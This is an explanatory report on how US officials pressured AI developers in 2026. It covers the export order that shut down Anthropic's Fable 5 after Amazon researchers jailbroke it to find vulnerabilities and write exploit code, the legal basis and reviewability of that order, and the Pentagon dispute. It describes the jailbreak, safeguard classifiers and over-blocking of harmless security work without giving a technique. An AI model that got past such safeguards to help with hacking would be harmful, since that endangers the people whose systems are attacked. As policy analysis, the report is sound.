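*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how a case can fail before a court considers whether officials made threats. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Officials had contacted the platforms repeatedly, sometimes angrily. But the platforms had begun restricting such posts before much of that contact, and had their own reasons to continue.

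The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake a person needs to sue. They had to connect a particular restriction on their posts to pressure from a particular official. Because they wanted an injunction, they also had to show that officials would probably cause them similar harm again. The three dissenters thought at least one of the users who sued had standing.

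### Could anyone challenge a request to delay a model?

The four factors from *Vullo* give different results for the two requests of 2026.

| Factor | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.6, June |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Officials said they opposed the plan; their exact words are unknown | OpenAI described a request |
| Power over the company | Contracts and possible export controls, not yet used on a model | The same powers, with export controls used on Anthropic two weeks earlier |
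| How the company took it | Anthropic called the talks "collaborative" | Altman called the result bad news |
| Mention of consequences | None reported | None reported |

The April request looks more like persuasion. A court could more easily find an implied threat in June, because the Fable 5 order was recent and OpenAI did not want the delay. But Vullo allegedly offered Lloyd's a specific bargain, and nobody has reported anything comparable here.

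Causation would be easier to prove than in *Murthy* because OpenAI publicly attributed its limited launch to the government. The company itself would clearly have standing, but it would be suing officials whose goodwill it needed for its next model, over a delay that lasted less than two weeks. Courts sometimes hear disputes about short restrictions that are likely to recur, but a judgment would come too late to help the original launch.

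A customer waiting for the model would have a harder time suing. In *Murthy*, the Court held that people cannot sue over officials' interference with speech they wanted to hear unless they have a specific connection to the speaker. One of the 70 organisations on Anthropic's April list might have had such a connection. But a foreign organisation operating abroad could not rely on the First Amendment at all, under a 2020 Supreme Court decision about overseas aid groups. Damages are unlikely for any plaintiff. The civil rights statute that allows suits against state officials, such as Vullo, does not apply to federal officials, and in 2022 the Court declined to create an equivalent claim against them for First Amendment retaliation.

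#### Whether releasing a model is speech

All of this assumes that releasing a model is protected speech, which no Supreme Court decision has settled. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to protection because they are models of human expression. On that view, a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) disagrees, on the grounds that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, unlike source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other.

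Whether model weights are speech matters most for developers who publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their weights private and offered answers as a service, so a court would probably ask whether the answers are speech, and whose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT can name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, which makes it odd to treat the answer as the company's message. The article accepts, however, that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbot's output was speech. In October 2026, Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* still described the status of weights as unclear, and recommended that any licensing system include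 speech protections regardless.

Even if a release is speech, a free-speech claim could fail because of the request's purpose. Officials who worry that a model can break into computers are objecting to what people could do with it, not to an opinion. Anthropic might reply that the administration disliked its politics. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company, and the administration had criticised Anthropic's ties to groups that donate to liberal causes. Those remarks would help to show a political motive. But OpenAI received a similar request without having a comparable feud with the government, which makes the security explanation more believable in both cases.

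### The case for and against governing by request

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Agency Threats* (2011) that informal methods such as warning letters, speeches and private meetings can be better than formal rules when an industry is changing fast and officials know little about a new technology. Officials can make a threat quickly and drop it easily if they have misunderstood the technology, whereas a binding rule takes a long time to write and may leave the industry stuck with their mistake for years. Wu finds informal methods much harder to justify in mature industries, where officials have had time to learn the facts.

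Frontier AI in 2026 fits his description well, since AISI's first results for Mythos Preview were out of date within about a month. The White House also reversed itself quickly, approving a longer list of Mythos users within weeks and clearing GPT-5.6 in 12 days, whereas the Italian case against OpenAI lasted three years.

Lars Noah, of the University of Florida, set out the opposing case in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). He defines arm-twisting as threatening to impose a sanction or withhold a benefit to win "voluntary" compliance with something an agency could not impose directly. Companies that depend on the agency usually give in, so courts rarely decide whether the agency exceeded its powers, and the agency can do the same to other companies. Derek Bambauer's *Against Jawboning* (2015) makes a related complaint about government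 pressure on internet companies and suggests more transparency as one remedy.

A federal agency that makes a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can examine. A request usually involves none of these steps. It is also hard to challenge, because courts generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a company can ignore a request without breaking the law. A request from the White House is even harder to challenge, because the statute that allows such reviews does not treat the president as an agency, and courts might well decide that his close advisers are not one either.

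Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation whom thezvi cites, warns that arbitrary informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation. Early access to a model like Mythos lets an organisation find weaknesses in its software before attackers do. Conner imagines an administration choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it because the list of partners is secret. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly criticises the June order for resting on "criteria the public has never seen".

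Wu's argument supports the requests of April and June better than it supports the secret framework of August. In April, officials faced a new kind of model and had to respond within weeks. By August they had settled on a procedure, so keeping it secret no longer saved them time. They have a good reason to classify the benchmarks, because publishing them could help a developer train a model to pass them, or show an attacker what to look for. That reason does not apply to the deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, or how a developer can contest a decision.

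## The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026

The White House's requests to developers in the spring of 2026 had no legal force, but on 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a legally binding order. Within five hours the company had switched off its two newest models for every customer. The department lifted the order 18 days later, after negotiations that also covered models Anthropic had not yet built.

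### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic trained it to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers to block any that got through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic warned at launch that some users would probably find jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

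Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within days and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

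Amazon may not have been the only source. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Neither outlet describes what the companies or the researcher told the government.

On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the call came at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and that the company had 90 minutes to comply. That would have put the deadline at 2:30 p.m. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

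In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. He cited export control law, although lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that people use over the internet. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

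### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone's access

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Under this "deemed export" rule, Lutnick's order covered a German engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Berlin. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

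The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Checking users' locations would have identified those abroad, whom the order also covered, but not foreign nationals inside the United States.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, describes the full shutdown as Anthropic's choice. Strictly speaking it was, because Lutnick had not barred Americans in the United States from using the models. But if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running, it would have risked breaking the order every time a foreign national logged in. Anthropic had more choice with Mythos 5, because it knew which organisations were using the model and could have told them to exclude foreign staff and anyone working abroad. Even that might have been impractical. When Lutnick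 let some organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, he explicitly included their foreign employees.

The shutdown also took the models off the market, as officials had asked by telephone. It is unclear whether Lutnick expected an order about foreign nationals to have that effect.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer with such checks could keep serving Americans in the United States under a similar order, but it would have to collect proof of citizenship from millions of people in advance.

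### Two accounts of the same Friday

The order's existence, its main terms and the time Anthropic received it are well documented, because Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies of the letter and Anthropic published a statement the same evening. The telephone calls that came before the order are not well documented. The table shows where the two sides differ and who made each claim.

| Point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
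|---|---|---|
| Before release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway (unnamed official) | The government approved the release (the company, and an unnamed person close to it) |
| First contact on Friday | Officials spent hours from early Friday asking Anthropic to pull the model (unnamed official) | The government called at 1 p.m. without earlier warning and set a 90-minute deadline (unnamed sources) |
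| Anthropic's answer | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak (David Sacks, by name) | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue (unnamed source) |
| Severity | The jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work (Sacks, by name) | It exposed minor flaws that other models can also find (the company) |

The two sides give conflicting accounts of when the talks began, which call records would settle. The disagreement over whether Anthropic refused may be partly a misunderstanding. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything". Anthropic was arguing at the time that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Its staff may have thought they were discussing how serious the problem was while officials heard a refusal.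 Fortune (2026) reports that senior officials told Politico the order was a last resort and that Bessent had warned Amodei he was making a bad decision.

Accounts from Anthropic's side also differ on whether officials explicitly approved Fable 5. One source told Axios only that the company had notified the government several times and that officials had not objected. Anthropic later claimed explicit approval. No law required approval, but the difference matters to other developers. If officials did approve Fable 5, they reversed themselves within days, and a developer could not rely on clearance for its next model.

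#### The reasons the government gave

Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times (2026), says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts could be accurate if he named a risk without giving evidence for it. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, though the company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

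In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the department to provide the facts behind its finding of a military intelligence risk and to explain its technical evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

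Some officials may have wanted export controls for other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's Albergotti cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order, but Sacks denied that it had any connection with that dispute. If the Post's report is right, Amazon's discovery gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

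### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. It says that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

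If those results are accurate, an attacker gained almost nothing from the jailbreak. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot to lose. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its statement on the night of the order had mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code, which it disclosed on 30 June.

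Officials were worried about what else a jailbreak might unlock. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only safeguards keep the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned with severe AI risks, argues that if Fable's safeguards are easy to bypass, the national security risk could be large enough to prompt intervention.

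The two sides therefore disagree about how much one bypass reveals about the rest of the safeguards. Anthropic ranks jailbreaks by what they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets answers that the classifiers block only as a precaution.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

Anthropic puts Amazon's jailbreak in the first group. It says its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before release without finding a universal jailbreak. That is good evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find, but a foreign intelligence service could spend far longer looking.

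#### The security researchers' open letter

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had only asked Fable 5 the kind of question that defenders ask. On Sunday 14 June Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday, including security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

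The signatories argued that other models could do the same work and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos explains that code demonstrating a vulnerability helps defenders as well as attackers. He says only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

SC Media quotes two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself and noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. The signatures show that many specialists doubted the government's case, but they do not replace an independent test, and it is unclear how many signatories had seen Amazon's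 report.

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a shared way of judging how serious a jailbreak is.

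On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed restricted and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Returning Mythos first makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they could vet each Mythos customer but not Fable 5's public users.

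On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. He announced that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

#### The new safeguard and CAISI's tests

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Officials had accepted a standard well short of a model nobody could jailbreak.

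When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities. If those results are right, an attacker whose request is blocked might get much the same help from Opus 4.8, and the classifier does little to stop them. If the results are wrong, the classifier may be useful, but Anthropic's main argument against the order is weaker.

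CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to an independent verdict, but it comes from Anthropic and without figures. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is awkward for Lutnick, because his own department's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led him to act.

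#### The commitments

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as described by DW from a Reuters report, said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to do three things:

1. Look for security risks and deal with them before others find them.
2. Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
3. Report malicious activity to the government.

He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

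Anthropic's own, longer list included promises to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could learn it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. A scale agreed before June would at least have given the two sides specific points to argue about during those 90 minutes.

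The government kept some control over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials about giving the model to more partners, including foreign ones.

### Whether the order reduced risk

The order kept attackers from using Fable 5 for more than two weeks, but they could still use the models that Anthropic says performed just as well on Amazon's tasks. The immediate benefit was probably small, unless Amazon or another caller told officials about something worse than what has become public. The government's earlier access to Anthropic's future models may be more useful, if its testers find problems before release.

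The order also hurt defenders, though perhaps less than Stamos and his co-signatories suggested. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked a lot of security work, and the letter says people joked about their strictness on launch day. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, but Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so they presumably still had Mythos Preview. The longer-term harm could be larger. In *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". If developers share that view, they may make future models refuse more of the work that defenders need.

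The order formally targeted foreign users, and some of them waited longest to regain access. American organisations regained Mythos 5 first, while foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting on 30 June. A foreign bank that had been using the model to find flaws in its software could do nothing to speed this up. Foreign customers may also hesitate to build products on American models that Washington can switch off overnight. Jim Reid, a Deutsche Bank strategist quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), thought the order would be bad news for US technology firms if it proved more than temporary.

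An independent laboratory could settle much of this by repeating Amazon's work on Fable 5 and on rival models, then spending several weeks trying to extend the jailbreak to more dangerous tasks. If it succeeded only with Fable 5, the officials' concern would look justified.

Anthropic could also search its own records. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and those records should show whether anyone other than a tester used this one before the shutdown. On 12 June it said only that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to harm. For defenders, the most useful figure would be how many serious flaws Glasswing partners fixed each week with and without Mythos 5.

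### Why the request failed and the order worked

Officials first tried moral suasion, without success. Complying would have been expensive for Anthropic, since it meant withdrawing its main new product three days after launch. The company may also have doubted that an order would follow, because the Commerce Department had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. If Anthropic is right that officials offered no written evidence, they had little to persuade it with. And if the first call really came at 1 p.m., they allowed less time for persuasion than a careful test of the jailbreak would have taken.

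A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had agreed to a smaller request and cut off the South Korean telecommunications company. The two sides dispute whether officials had threatened export controls over that case, but either way, losing one customer cost Anthropic very little.

The order of 12 June took both models offline in less than five hours. By comparison, California's DMV took 11 days to suspend Cruise's permits after receiving the full video. Lutnick could act faster partly because he did not have to show Anthropic his evidence first, and partly because Anthropic ran the models as a service and could switch them off itself.

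The order also improved the government's position in the negotiations that followed. On Friday afternoon officials had wanted Anthropic to fix one jailbreak or withdraw two models. By the end of June Anthropic had made commitments about future models, and officials could restore the restrictions if it broke those commitments. But the government also had reason to settle. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The administration gave up its reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

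One administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would now have to go through the administration. Lutnick's order applied only to Anthropic, so the administration was still only requesting this of every other developer.

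## Whether the Fable 5 order was lawful and who could review it

No court decided whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had the power to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He relied on export law to control a service used over the internet, and he withdrew the order before any judge ruled on it. Courts did rule on another federal action against Anthropic, the Pentagon's March 2026 decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and reached opposite results under two similar statutes.

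### How an "is informed" letter works

Lutnick's power over Anthropic came from Congress in four steps:

1. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the Commerce Department authority over exports of items that have both civilian and military uses.
2. Under that act, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations. These list items that need an export licence and, in Part 744, add rules about dangerous uses and users.
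3. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a stated activity. The requirement applies immediately, even if the item is not on the list.
4. The company must stop the activity until it has a licence, or risk civil and criminal penalties.

Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve foreign nationals, so the licence requirement was not formally a ban. But the company could not identify most of them, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications, so quick approval was unlikely.

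Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, without the public consultation that a new rule normally involves. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), such letters to chip companies concern specific customers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and a public rule often follows. No previous order had covered every foreign national in the world.

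Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, deals with military-intelligence activity by users from a fixed set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter went much further, covering anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

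A defender of the order could reply that an intelligence officer can easily use an account registered in a friendly country, so a restriction limited to the listed countries would not work. That worry is reasonable, but the officer could also use an American's account, and the order did not apply to Americans in the United States.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A frontier model fits that description better than it fits a rule about military intelligence. But an export control requires an export, and it is not obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything.

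### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

The deemed-export rule, which Lutnick needed to cover foreign nationals inside the United States, applies only to a release of "technology" or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it does not necessarily count. The order's legality therefore depends largely on what a person receives when using Fable 5.

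#### Access to the weights

Export law applies most clearly to the model's weights. Rozenshtein calls them the technology itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving a foreign national access to them is probably a release. Some doubt remains because the deemed-export rule excludes object code (the machine-readable form of a program), and weights are no easier for people to read.

However, Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. A control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, and everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

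#### A dangerous answer

Rozenshtein also considers whether a single answer from Fable 5 could be an export. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a user in another country working instructions for building such software, the answer might be controlled technology. A release would then be easy to show, because the user would have the text.

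This theory covers only a small share of what people ask a chatbot. A foreign lawyer who asks Fable 5 to shorten a contract receives nothing that export law controls. Officials could still justify a ban on all foreign use if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, but the two sides disagreed about whether they were. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models rather than their answers, and that he never identified a controlled item the answers would help someone make. Answers the models have not yet generated may also count only as potential access.

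#### Ordinary use over the internet

The order took both models offline because it covered ordinary use, which is where its legal basis is weakest. When a customer in Berlin sends a prompt, the reply crosses the border, but the model stays on its server and the customer never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

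Commerce could argue that use of a model eventually lets others copy it through distillation. A developer distills a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models this way. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, turn it back into something like the original source code. Distillation also takes far more questions than most customers ask, so the risk would more easily justify cutting off suspicious accounts than cutting off everyone.

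In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House acted because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The bill is only modest evidence of a gap in existing law, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that officials already claim.

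Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. If Commerce argued that letting people use Fable 5 releases the model, Anthropic could reply that it had therefore released Fable 5 to the general public three days before the order, which might exempt it. This defence would be much weaker for Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners.

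#### Other laws the government might have used

Commerce could have tried to put the models on its public list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule had added an entry for model weights, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled American innovation.

The Treasury's sanctions powers fit online services better, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency-powers statute that authorizes those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and Fable 5's answers may count as such materials. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it could not have acted the same way.

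Rozenshtein's view that the order had a plausible legal basis is therefore right for only part of the order. Commerce had a good case for restricting weights and an arguable one for restricting dangerous answers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the rest as extending export law to the mere use of a model. If a court had upheld only the control on weights, the public could have kept using Fable 5.

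### Why the order was hard to challenge in court

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency then has to produce the record it relied on, and a judge can overturn a decision that was arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. Congress removed most export controls from this system. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the department's work under the 2018 act from the usual rules on public consultation and hearings and from the usual judicial review. Congress included a similar exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979, according to a history of export law from the National Academies Press.

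Section 4821 makes two exceptions, both for penalty proceedings. Anthropic might have obtained a formal hearing by ignoring the order and waiting for a civil fine, but that would have been reckless because its executives could also have faced criminal charges.

The exemption does not stop a court from hearing a constitutional claim. Anthropic could have argued that Lutnick was punishing it for its opinions, or that it was entitled to a hearing before losing its main new product. A company can also argue that an agency acted entirely outside its statute. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted such a claim under the 1979 act, ruling that a Commerce official had no power to reverse an administrative judge's decision.

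Claims of that kind rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confined them to cases where an agency has gone wholly beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A judge might therefore think that Commerce had misread the word "release" and still let the order stand.

#### Legion's lawsuit

The company that sued was a customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian firm that makes software for lawyers. It filed its case in Washington on 23 June. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the order had cut off Legion's software developers in Canada, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion wanted the court to set the order aside and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's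 advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion relied on its contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion was in a good position to sue because the order directly covered its Canadian developers, who were foreign nationals. An American customer with only American staff would have found it harder to sue, since Commerce could have blamed Anthropic for shutting out people the order allowed it to serve.

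Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July. Legion could have argued that the dispute was not over, because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. But it had its tool back and, as a small company, had little reason to pay for a test case.

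#### Why Anthropic did not sue

Anthropic did not join Legion's case. A spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to settle the matter quickly. In March, by contrast, Anthropic had sued the Pentagon five days after receiving formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk.

The company had more to gain from negotiating in June than in March. In June, it was losing customers with each day offline, officials were offering a way to restore service, and export law gave it a weaker case in court. A settlement in March would have required it to drop two restrictions it considered essential on the military's use of its models.

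The government also benefited from settling before a judge could rule. If a judge had held that using a model is not an export, Commerce would have lost its main means of restricting any developer's online service. Officials could still threaten to use that power after the settlement.

### What Congress learned

Members of Congress asked Commerce in June for the facts behind the order, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, supplied few of them when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

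That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI may have changed its mind after the order, Anthropic may have described CAISI's view too favourably, or officials may have acted on something else. Kessler could clear this up by publishing the date and main findings of whatever assessment Lutnick had on 12 June.

Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the voluntary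 process in the president's June order.

This makes the process sound less than voluntary. It also suggests that officials think an untested reading of export law gives them standing power over every developer.

Congress can influence export controls, though slowly. The bureau was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and Congress could attach conditions to the money. The law also requires the president to notify two congressional committees, with reasons, before changing the export regulations. A letter to one company does not change the regulations, so Lutnick apparently did not have to notify the committees before he restricted Fable 5.

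### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for many purposes, including some offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without restrictions.

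Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth issued formal designations under two statutes. Both let him keep a risky supplier out of certain government systems, but they define the risk differently:

- Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the danger is that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.
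- Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the danger is that "any person" may sabotage an information-technology product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

The Pentagon justified the designation by arguing that it could not depend on a supplier that might limit what its models would do in wartime. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was retaliating against it for its public views on AI safety.

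At the Pentagon, Hegseth objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, whereas Lutnick acted in June after officials decided that the restrictions were too easy to bypass.

#### The ruling in California

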